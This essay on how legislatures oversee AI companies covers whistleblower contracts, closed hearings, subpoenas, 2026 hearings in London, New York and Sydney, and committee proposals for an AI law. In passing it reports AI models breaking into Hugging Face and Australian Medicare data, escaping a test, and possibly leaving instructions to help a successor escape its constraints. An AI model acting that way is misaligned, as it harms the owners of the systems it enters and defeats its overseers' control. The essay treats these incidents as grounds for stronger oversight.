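Legislatures employ some experts of their own, the only people in this group whom legislators can direct. Research services such as the Congressional Research Service and the House of Commons Library answer members' questions and write briefings, mostly from public material. Audit offices check how government bodies spend money and do their work, and have legal rights to see those bodies' records. Technology assessment offices study the likely effects of new technologies and how legislators could respond.

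Independent testers, auditors, legislative staff and whistleblowers cannot normally demand an AI company's unpublished test results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, ran into this limit in an April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. It listed risks such as unsafe systems and weak accountability but could say little definite about them, partly because private developers do not disclose some key technical information.

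An audit office can still examine the government's testers. GAO could tell Congress, without any company's permission, how many models the US centre asked to see, how many it received, and whether its staff had enough time with them. The Senate bill would instead have GAO review federal regulations that may be holding back AI innovation.

Congress once had an office for this kind of subject, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and of senators and representatives. The office's scientists wrote about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to health care. They set out options instead of recommending one, partly to keep the trust of both parties.

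Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own, and they ended the office's funding in 1995. The office cost about $22 million a year, more than twice the present budget of the US testing centre even before adjusting for inflation. Critics thought its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work, and some Republicans suspected it of favouring Democrats. Its defenders said a single good report could save far more than the office cost. GAO has since taken over some of the office's work, and it set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

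The complaint about speed would be more serious for AI. The office often took a year or two to finish a study, while OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra four weeks after its first warning. An assessment office could not have judged Astra in time. But it could have explained to members beforehand what a test of hacking ability can establish, how a company can get a flattering score, and which documents to request, all of which would stay useful for later models.

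Other parliaments have begun to build their own knowledge of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) describes a committee on AI that the Irish parliament set up in November 2024 for an initial term of two and a half years. The committee relies heavily on an outside council of academics for advice. In December 2025 it published an interim report that called for stronger regulators, among other things, and its members now think a permanent committee may be best. South Africa's parliament is training its members in the basics. Khusela Sangoni, who chairs its communications committee, argued that parliaments can't effectively regulate what they do not yet fully understand.

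Most of this work concerns how governments and parliaments themselves use AI. The Irish committee oversees AI in government departments, and its members may learn enough from this to question a developer. But checking a school's chatbot is quite different from checking a developer's claim that its model can't help someone make a virus.

### What former employees can tell legislators

Former employees may know what a company left out of its report, and they don't speak to legislators on the company's behalf. Four gave evidence at the business committee's hearing on 13 October. They questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial terms that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law.

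Others have gone to the public first. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were not "acting responsibly" in a race towards self-improving AI. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who did not resign, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Hubinger also believed Anthropic was trying its best, though it had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people.

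A committee can do little with such a statement alone. Hubinger's figure is an expert's opinion, and another expert may give a much lower one. He published it while working at Anthropic, so a researcher there can evidently discuss the general danger of AI in public. Staff have a harder time disclosing that a particular test failed in March, or that a manager overruled the person who wanted to delay a launch. A legislature needs those facts to check a company's promises.

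Former employees have limits as witnesses. They know their own team best, their knowledge goes out of date within months, and some leave angry. But a committee doesn't have to take their word. If a witness can name a document and its date, the committee can ask the company for the document, which is usually better evidence than the witness's opinion of the company.

### Contracts and shares

Non-disclosure agreements forbid staff to reveal confidential information, which at an AI company can include nearly everything about an unreleased model. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, even when it is true and reveals nothing confidential. Some contracts also require disputes to go to private arbitration, which keeps cases that might have alerted legislators out of open court.

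Money is often a stronger deterrent. AI companies pay much of their employees' income in shares that they earn gradually. Suppose a researcher has a $4 million grant that vests in equal parts over four years. If she resigns in protest after one year, she gives up $3 million. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested. Even vested shares may be hard to sell, because a private company usually controls when and to whom its employees can sell them.

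In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take back equity that departing staff had already earned if they did not sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. Staff would still have had reason to keep quiet, because they could not know whether the company would carry out the threat.

The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* recommends a law under which employers could not stop staff from telling the government about a serious risk to the public, an illegal act, or a breach of the company's public commitments. Contract terms that forbade such disclosures would be unenforceable, and staff could share possible trade secrets with the relevant oversight bodies. The law would also protect contractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

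It is important for whistleblower law to cover public commitments because a company can break a promise in its safety framework without breaking any law. An employee who reveals the broken promise may have no protection under a statute that covers only illegal acts. The law would also have to name legislatures among the bodies to which staff may speak, which California's SB 53 does not do.

New Jersey's Assembly took a gentler approach in January 2025, passing a resolution that urged companies to promise voluntarily not to retaliate against staff or use non-disparagement agreements, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*. The resolution asks companies to make another voluntary commitment, to protect staff who might reveal that a company had broken its existing ones.

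Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from suing a witness in a British court over evidence given to a select committee. An American company could still sue in an American court, and privilege doesn't restore shares the witness has lost. It also doesn't cover what the witness tells a journalist after the hearing.

### Hearing evidence in private

A committee can hear a nervous witness or review a secret test result in a closed session. Select committees in the House of Commons may take evidence in private and decide later what to publish. Parliament also has an Intelligence and Security Committee whose members may see secret material, though the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. American committees can vote to close a hearing.

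Legislatures have good reasons to use these powers for AI. A description of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it, and a witness may be willing to speak only if the employer never finds out. A closed session also removes a company's best excuse for refusing to answer, which is that the public would hear its trade secrets.

But members who learn something in secret can't use it in debate. If a senator hears in private that a model failed an important test, she can't tell voters why she wants a stricter law, and a colleague who heard the same evidence and did nothing faces no criticism. The company also avoids publicity, which Bovens counted among the consequences of accountability. A company could therefore prefer closed sessions and offer a committee a frank private briefing in place of a public hearing.

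Secrecy can also cut members off from the experts they need. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on a new surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate the programme, because the rules barred him from consulting staff or counsel. A legislator shown the results of a weapons test under similar rules would be in much the same position. A committee that expects to hear such evidence needs some technical staff cleared to attend.

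A committee can also limit what stays secret. The method for getting past a filter may need protection for years, but the committee can usually disclose that the filter failed. After a closed session, it can publish the questions it asked, say which ones the company answered, and give its own judgment on whether the company kept its promise.

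## Letters, hearings and subpoenas

Before a committee can hear a company's evidence, it has to get the company to answer. A letter is the weakest way to do this, since the company can ignore it. An invitation to a hearing puts more pressure on the company, because reporters will notice if it stays away and the committee may be able to issue a subpoena (a summons in Britain) ordering it to attend. A subpoena's force depends on what the legislature can do to someone who disobeys.

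### What follows a refusal

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". Committees nearly always invite witnesses first. If someone declines, the committee can issue a formal summons, and if the person still refuses, it can ask the House to find them in contempt. The House last fined anyone in 1666 and has not jailed anyone since the nineteenth century, so the likely penalty is a reprimand. In April 2019 the House admonished Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, for refusing to appear before a committee investigating disinformation. The reprimand did not prevent him from becoming the prime minister's chief adviser by the end of July.

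A British summons also has no force abroad, where most heads of AI companies live. When Mark Zuckerberg declined the same committee's invitations in 2018, the committee could do little except threaten to summon him the next time he entered the country. Its power to demand documents proved more useful. That November it obtained internal Facebook documents from an American businessman who was suing the company and was visiting London, and it published many of them in December.

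In the US, a witness who defies a congressional subpoena can go to prison for up to a year. The full House or Senate has to vote to refer the case to federal prosecutors, who may decide not to pursue it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. Congress can also ask a judge to order the witness to comply, as the Senate did in 2016 with the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath. But the majority party controls the committees, and therefore controls which subpoenas they issue.

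New York's city charter lets the City Council summon witnesses and question them under oath. The council can't punish a refusal itself. It can ask the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, to enforce the subpoena (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). Anyone who defied the judge's order would be in contempt of court. A company based in another state might argue that the council had no authority over it, or that the inquiry went beyond the city's business. Still, the council needs only a judge to enforce its subpoena, while a committee of Congress needs a vote of its whole chamber before it can ask for a prosecution.

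### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 members of the two Houses of the UK Parliament signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, then published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. At Seoul, Google had promised to be open with the public about how it assessed and managed risks, unless disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It had also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. The signatories argued that a company could not keep these promises while people were using a model they knew nothing about.

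The Seoul text sets no deadline for publication, and Google relied on this in its defence. The company had called the March release "experimental" and planned to publish the model card when the model became generally available. On that reading, a company can offer a model to the public and postpone the safety report for as long as it calls the model experimental. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its test reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outside parties that had tested each model.

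Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, Gemini 2.5 among them. This did not address the letter's complaint, which was about what Google had told the public and when. A test by AISI does not make any results public.

Google did not admit a breach, and no official body ruled on the accusation. The letter's signatories had the better argument about the promise's purpose, but its wording also allowed Google's reading. They had written as individual members, not as a committee, so they could not follow the letter with a summons. Their most useful contribution was probably the definition of deployment, which a committee could put to every company that signed at Seoul.

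### Letters from committees and from the minority

A letter from a committee has more weight, since the committee can call the company in if the reply is poor. In September 2025 the Commons Treasury Committee wrote to six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI, about the AI they supply to financial firms, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance* (2025) reported. The committee published the answers about three weeks later, according to UK Parliament's *Responses from AI providers to the Treasury Committee, dated 9 October 2025* (2025). Written replies have some advantages over spoken ones, because the company can check its facts and anyone can compare the answers. But the company's lawyers also have three weeks to remove anything definite, and the committee can't ask follow-up questions on the spot.

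After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister rather than to OpenAI. This followed the usual chain of accountability, but the minister may know little more about the attack than OpenAI has told the government.

In Congress, the minority party can often do little more than send letters. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August 2026 and gave it two weeks to reply. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican majority under Speaker Mike Johnson could arrange that.

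Three House Democrats later wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the company formed when SpaceX merged with xAI. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* reports that they asked for a complete list, by 2 October, of attempts by the companies' models to get into outside systems. A company can decline such a request from the minority without penalty. But if it sends a list that omits a break-in, and the break-in later comes to light, members can show that the company either hid the incident or didn't know about it.

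### Four companies at the House of Commons

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also began with letters. On 22 September 2026 it sent ten questions to Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and gave them a week to say whether they would attend a hearing. All four accepted. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" the companies, but UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee's announcement, describes an invitation.

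The announcement listed three of the committee's questions. The committee asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require it. It asked whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including signs that human control may be failing. It also asked what would stop competition from causing a race to the bottom. None of these questions is about whether a company met its own targets, so they do not fit well with the idea that targets crowd out political questions. The risk here was instead that MPs would debate future rules with the companies and never check whether the companies had kept their existing promises.

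The hearing on 13 October gave them little time for either. The timetable in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) put former employees and other researchers at two o'clock, the companies at three and officials at four. Asking each of four companies ten questions in one hour would allow 90 seconds for each question and answer. The order was sensible, though, because MPs could question the companies about the first panel's evidence immediately afterwards.

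None of the four sent its chief executive. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith and OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, their heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, a senior director, and Meta sent Rob Sherman, its vice-president for global policy. The committee could not have compelled Booth-Smith to attend, because he is a member of the House of Lords and a Commons committee can't summon a peer.

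The clearest disagreement was over mandatory rules. Booth-Smith told MPs that rules should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Duff Gordon was more cautious, saying that some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan. Asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, Larter replied that Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for particular industries and was not starting from scratch.

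Larter and Sherman did not say no, but their answers left both companies free to support or oppose a bill later, because a standard can be voluntary or binding, and a regulator for banks or medicines may have no power over how a company trains a general model. Duff Gordon's support was also limited, because a company that reports an incident can still decide for itself what to release.

The answers about safety were less definite. Duff Gordon cited the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that OpenAI was not racing to the bottom. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This adds to the reason reported in September, but OpenAI still had not published a standard for what counts as "enough". Booth-Smith said that Anthropic thought its deployed models were safe,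 and also that AI could do real harm by helping people create biological or chemical weapons. The MPs could have followed up by asking what evidence allowed the company to believe both.

Byrne told Wired that the session was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. By that standard it worked. But his statement also means that the chair had reached his conclusion before the witnesses spoke. This is common in politics, but it gives a company some excuse for treating the hearing as a performance.

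The next day the committee announced an inquiry that would stay open after each piece of work finished. It planned to track companies' commitments, return to unanswered questions and check what companies told it against independent evidence, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This is much closer to police-patrol oversight than a single hearing is. In November the committee published a report calling for a new law.

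### Whether a company can recall a model

Two of the four company witnesses had already appeared before Parliament in November 2023, when Sherman, for Meta, and Larter, then at Microsoft, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether either company could recall a model, or stop its further deployment, if someone identified it as unsafe.

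PC Gamer reported that Sherman thought the answer depended "on what the technology is and how it's being used". He then described the precautions a company can take before release and the guide Meta had published for firms using its Llama models. Larter didn't answer, though the committee was short of time. Meta had let people download Llama and run it on their own computers. A company can't take back a copy that someone else holds, so a plain no would have told the committee more about open release than anything else Sherman said.

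MPs got fuller answers in 2026 when they asked about a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. According to TVN24, Anthropic said it would withdraw the model, while OpenAI promised to investigate immediately but otherwise only listed steps it could take. TVN24's report is in Polish, so the difference may be smaller in the original English. Both companies' witnesses also volunteered that a developer can't always withdraw a model, which Sherman had avoided saying.

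The newer question probably helped by naming who would give the warning and asking for a response, while Stowell's asked about a general ability. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their best models on servers they or their partners run, so a truthful answer was also less awkward for them than it had been for Meta. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the Commons committee heard in its inquiry that some models can't be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied.

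### New York's subpoenas

The New York City Council met more resistance. Its speaker, Julie Menin, wrote to the heads of five companies between 15 and 17 September 2026, asking them to testify at a hearing on 5 October. According to Stan, only Meta agreed by the deadline of Friday 25 September. Google and Anthropic declined. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four companies, to go out from 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday, and Anthropic agreed late that night.

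SpaceXAI had not replied, so Menin served it with a subpoena on Monday. The subpoena required Elon Musk or another representative of the AI unit to appear, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). The council had also said that its investigation would help it decide whether the risks called for immediate legislation. A court would look for a legislative purpose like this if the company challenged the subpoena.

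Three of the companies changed their minds within two days of learning that a subpoena was coming. Two weeks after its refusal, Anthropic argued for binding rules when it gave evidence in London. These positions may be consistent, since a company can want national laws and doubt that a city council is the right body to question it. Even so, a company that supports regulation may decline to appear when a legislature asks.

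The New York City Council's AI oversight hearing lasted nearly ten hours and brought together all 51 members. Menin told reporters that SpaceX had sent a letter instead of a witness, saying it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. According to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*, the council then formally notified the company that it would go to the state Supreme Court, and two days after the council announced this step, SpaceX agreed to testify without a judge having to rule.

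On 16 October the company's senior manager of global government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified by video. Devin Kim, a former employee who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot Grok, said at the same hearing that only three of the company's 200 technical staff had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she did not know about his dismissal or his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

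If that was true, the company had sent someone who could not answer the main question. The subpoena allowed this because it accepted any representative. American civil courts have a better rule. A party to a lawsuit can list the subjects it wants to ask about, and the company must then send a witness who has prepared on them using whatever information the company can reasonably obtain. A council could write its subpoenas the same way.

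Menin produced the best evidence of the day herself by showing that Grok would make a sexualised image of her within seconds. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reports that she called the company's testimony not credible. Her demonstration needed no access to company records, and Castillo Madrid could only offer to have the safety team look into it. But this method works only for failures that a member of the public can reproduce. No councillor could have tested an unreleased model, or tried to get instructions for a biological weapon on camera.

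### Asking for a pledge and a probability

At the first New York hearing, Menin asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to pledge under oath that they would not release a model that failed either an internal test or a test by outside evaluators the company had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not launch models it did not consider safe, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. She added that it had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again.

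Dwyer had replaced Menin's condition with a weaker one. Under the pledge, a failed test would stop the release, while under Dwyer's version OpenAI could look at the failed test and still consider the model safe. Dwyer had some reason to avoid the stricter wording, since tests can be faulty and a company that had to stop after any failure might set itself easier tests. A better question might have been whether OpenAI had ever released a model that failed one of its own safety tests, and why.

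Council members also wanted the companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had worked on measuring risks for four years and found it complicated. He pointed to its published reports on how likely it considers some of these threats. Anthropic's Risk Reports use ratings such as "very low" and "low", and two readers may take the same rating to mean quite different probabilities. Shane Cahill of Meta described a multilayered safety system and said he did not want to be imprecise. Alice Friend of Google said science could not yet support precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks.

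Even a rough estimate of the risk would help a legislator, because a company could describe both a 1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe as low. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 each year, it would be about 1% over ten years (1 − 0.999¹⁰). If it were 1 in 100 each year, it would be nearly 10% over ten years. Someone might accept the 1% risk in return for better medicines but refuse the 10% risk.

Friend's objection is serious, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. Her answer was also more informative than a made-up figure. The council learned from it that Google releases models without a precise estimate of the worst risks, so the council could have asked what Google uses instead and which result would have stopped its last release.

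Dwyer conceded under oath that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to ensure that AI is safe, and said that her company, OpenAI, supported regulation of the most advanced models.

### Inquiries that followed a break-in

Two other inquiries in the same months began with an incident, so they are closer to fire-alarm oversight. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, when it reviewed its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the Australian government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

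OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, faced a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had declined to appear. Australia's Parliament can fine or imprison people for contempt, but it can't enforce a summons in California.

Kwon began with an apology. When a committee member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, which was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He told the committee that OpenAI now notified victims immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened, and that it had reported a new breach to New South Wales within 48 hours. He also said OpenAI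 was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support a law on disclosing incidents.

OpenAI set the new notification rule for itself and can drop it as freely as it adopted it. But Kwon stated the rule specifically enough that others can check whether OpenAI follows it. If another Australian agency learns of a breach three weeks late, the committee can confront him with what he said.

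Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches in Australia. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said. Because he described the search as well as the result, the committee could ask what the search might have missed, although it had only Anthropic's account of both.

The hearing also concentrated on one side of the story. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra as well. OpenAI's witness had little reason to raise the government's delays while apologizing, but the messages recorded them whether or not anyone was willing to discuss them.

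In September, US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and wider allegations about the dangers of AI. Because his party controls the Senate's committees, he was better placed to obtain a subpoena than the House Democrats who had written to OpenAI the month before. The week after Hawley opened his investigation, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders urging them to pass legislation. In the letter, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they noted that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its model had broken into Hugging Face, and argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents". The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and Johnson had cancelled the final day of votes.

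Australians could not warn anyone about a breach that OpenAI had not yet disclosed, so they depended on the company that had caused the damage to tell them. OpenAI was slow to do so, but a less transparent company might never have sent the email. This is a strong argument for the mandatory reporting that OpenAI now supports.

### What the answers are worth

Public questioning is a good way to get a company's position on record. Before October, legislators could only guess whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind would support a binding law. Each company will now find it harder to tell one parliament something different from what it told another. Having the companies appear together also weakened any claim that the whole industry opposed regulation, since two of its leading firms had asked for some.

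Questioning is a much worse way to find out what happened inside a company. Nobody at these hearings could check how many Anthropic transcripts a search had covered, or how often GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to refuse. An oath makes it riskier to lie deliberately, but it doesn't help when witnesses are mistaken, haven't inquired into the matter, or are giving an opinion. October's hearings didn't reveal how many times OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The company's count came out in November, through California's lawsuit.

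Company statements made before a hearing are even less useful if nobody follows up on them. Meta, for example, wrote to the New York council that "safety is core to everything we do", a claim that no evidence could prove false.

The questions that drew definite answers in 2026 tended to have some of these features:

- They concerned a particular event with known dates, and the legislature had its own information about it. Kwon could not plausibly deny a late email to the government that had received it.
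- They named a trigger and asked what the company would do. MPs specified a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies, which left less room for general remarks about responsible use.
- They asked for a view on a particular legal duty, such as reporting incidents, and went to several companies in turn, so that an evasive reply stood out beside a plain one.
- They asked what the company had searched or changed, as in the exchange with Orr, and this gave members something to verify later.

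These patterns come from a handful of hearings, and a company's interests affect its answer at least as much as the wording of the question. Larter and Sherman were asked the same question about binding rules as their competitors, but avoided it. OpenAI and Anthropic were already calling for regulation, so they risked little by answering directly.

A committee can respond to evasion by keeping a list of the questions a witness didn't answer. It can send them to the company the next day with a deadline, publish the reply, and call back someone who knows the subject if the reply is no better. The Commons committee has said it will return to unanswered questions. It could start by asking Meta which of its current models it can recall.

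## How a legislature turns what it learns into a decision

A committee can't make law on its own, even when a company answers its questions directly. British select committees make recommendations to the government, which normally replies to a report within two months and can reject every recommendation. If ministers agree that Britain needs a new law, they still have to draft a bill, find time for it and get it through both Houses, which can take a year or more. Companies keep releasing models in the meantime, and they don't need permission to do so.

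Members can introduce their own bills, but these rarely become law without government support. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to Britain's security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes it as arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK so far, but unlikely to get much further.

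Committees of Congress can write and amend bills themselves, but the bills still stall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write the package, called the process "frustratingly slow." The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on the most dangerous models, was still waiting for a hearing.

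### How often governments take a committee's advice

*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, examined what happened to recommendations that seven Commons select committees made between 1997 and 2010. Russell and Benton sorted the recommendations by the size of the change proposed, then checked which ones the government accepted in its replies and which it carried out. The government accepted around 40% and implemented a similar share. When a committee wanted a significant change of policy, it succeeded about a third of the time.

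These figures are better than many people would guess, but they don't measure influence very well. A government can accept a recommendation because it already planned to do the same thing. It can also change a policy before a committee reports, to avoid criticism, and counting recommendations would miss that.

The figure of a third is more relevant to an AI bill, and even that may be optimistic, because ministers can make many significant changes by issuing guidance or moving money, while a bill also needs parliamentary time that other departments want.

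### Four reports in 39 months

In an August 2023 interim report on how Britain should govern AI, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a tightly focused AI bill. Rishi Sunak's government did not include one in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the bills a government plans for the coming session.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a softer line in May 2024, in the last report of that parliament. According to its announcement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee judged that Britain was right to leave AI to the existing regulator in each sector, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate. It asked ministers to state the criteria that would trigger a law and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether AI had met them. If ministers had agreed, Parliament would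 have received about ten of these reports by November 2026.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech but had not introduced a bill to do this by mid-October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

Members of the House of Lords kept asking about the policy. In January 2026 one peer complained that it had stalled and that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy rules without knowing whether any would come. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries the speech in *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In June Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked what the government thought of the case for an AI bill covering every sector. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June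 2026* (2026) records the reply, in which the minister cited a different bill, on "regulating for growth", as an example of how the government would modernise regulation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026. The Commons business committee called for one on 18 November, about 39 months after the science committee's first request. In between, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

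Not all of the 39 months can fairly be counted as delay, because the country had an election and later a change of prime minister, the science committee had become less insistent by 2024, and the committees wanted different laws. But the two committees that reported in 2026 had far more evidence than the first one, including the attack on Hugging Face, and they still had to begin by asking for a bill.

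The companies moved much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, counted 17 changes in the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A committee that takes evidence on the best model available and publishes three months later will probably be describing a model that a competitor has overtaken. But a new leader may be only slightly better than the last, so the count is a poor guide to how quickly the danger grows, and a sensible law would not need revising each time the lead changed.

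### What the business committee proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's protection:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. Officials have no legal right to examine a model.
3. Companies don't need independent verification of their safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
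5. Companies don't have to prove that a system is safe before releasing it.
6. Companies don't have to report incidents.
7. Officials can't restrict or halt a dangerous model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to get redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator that can halt a dangerous model needs to know what level of danger justifies halting it, and an independent tester needs to know what to test for. If Parliament filled the other nine gaps and left this one, officials might end up enforcing each company's own thresholds, much as California does under SB 53.

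The Hugging Face attack exposed the fourth gap. OpenAI's models broke out during a test, before anyone had decided to release the more capable of the two, so a law that applied only from release would have come too late. The committee therefore wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already on sale. It also wants companies to report near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law, and to reassess a system after any material change in its abilities, safeguards or use.

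The committee divided the work among three bodies. Ministers would set the level of risk the country accepts. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits.

Suppose ministers banned companies from offering any model in Britain that could break into a hospital's computers without human help. AISI would test the model and report what it could do. The regulator would decide whether the company had crossed the limit, and could suspend the service if it had. An MP who thought the limit was too lax would question the minister. A company would challenge the regulator's decision if it thought the evidence had been misread.

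If ministers set the limit, someone who answers to Parliament would decide how much risk to allow, which addresses the main worry about targets that companies set for themselves. But unless the bill required a vote in Parliament, ministers could set a limit by announcing it, and MPs could object only in the usual ways. Ministers can also be as vague as companies. A limit of "no unreasonable risk" would leave the regulator or the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

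Keeping AISI separate from the regulator has a practical advantage. AISI's staff learn a lot from companies that cooperate willingly, and a company might tell them less if they could also punish it. But the regulator would then need its own experts to understand AISI's findings, and few such people exist.

Besides the proposed bill, the committee wants a duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing AI, an international convention, and a strategy that explains how all of these fit together. The committee gives good reasons to think that no single measure would be enough, but a long list lets a government accept the easy items and promise to study the rest. The committee asked for the bill in the next parliamentary session, which would probably mean 2027 even if ministers agreed at once.

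### One body or three

The human rights committee preferred a single body. Its chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced the superintelligence bill. He wanted a regulator to "set policy, monitor performance and with the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

The two committees had partly different concerns. The human rights committee began with people who lose a benefit or a job because of an automated decision and never find out that a computer made it. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted the new body to regulate the whole AI supply chain. Riskier systems would face stricter duties, and the law would ban uses incompatible with human rights. The business committee focused on dangerous systems from a few developers.

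A single regulator is easier for people to find and harder for companies to play off against other bodies. If a model caused serious harm, nobody could say that gathering the evidence, setting the limit or enforcing it was another office's job. However, a regulator that sets policy also decides how much risk to accept, and voters can't remove its head. The business committee's design is better on that point, while the human rights committee's is better for someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know where to complain. Parliament could combine the two by giving one regulator all the enforcement and letting ministers set the limits.

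### Burnham's first answer

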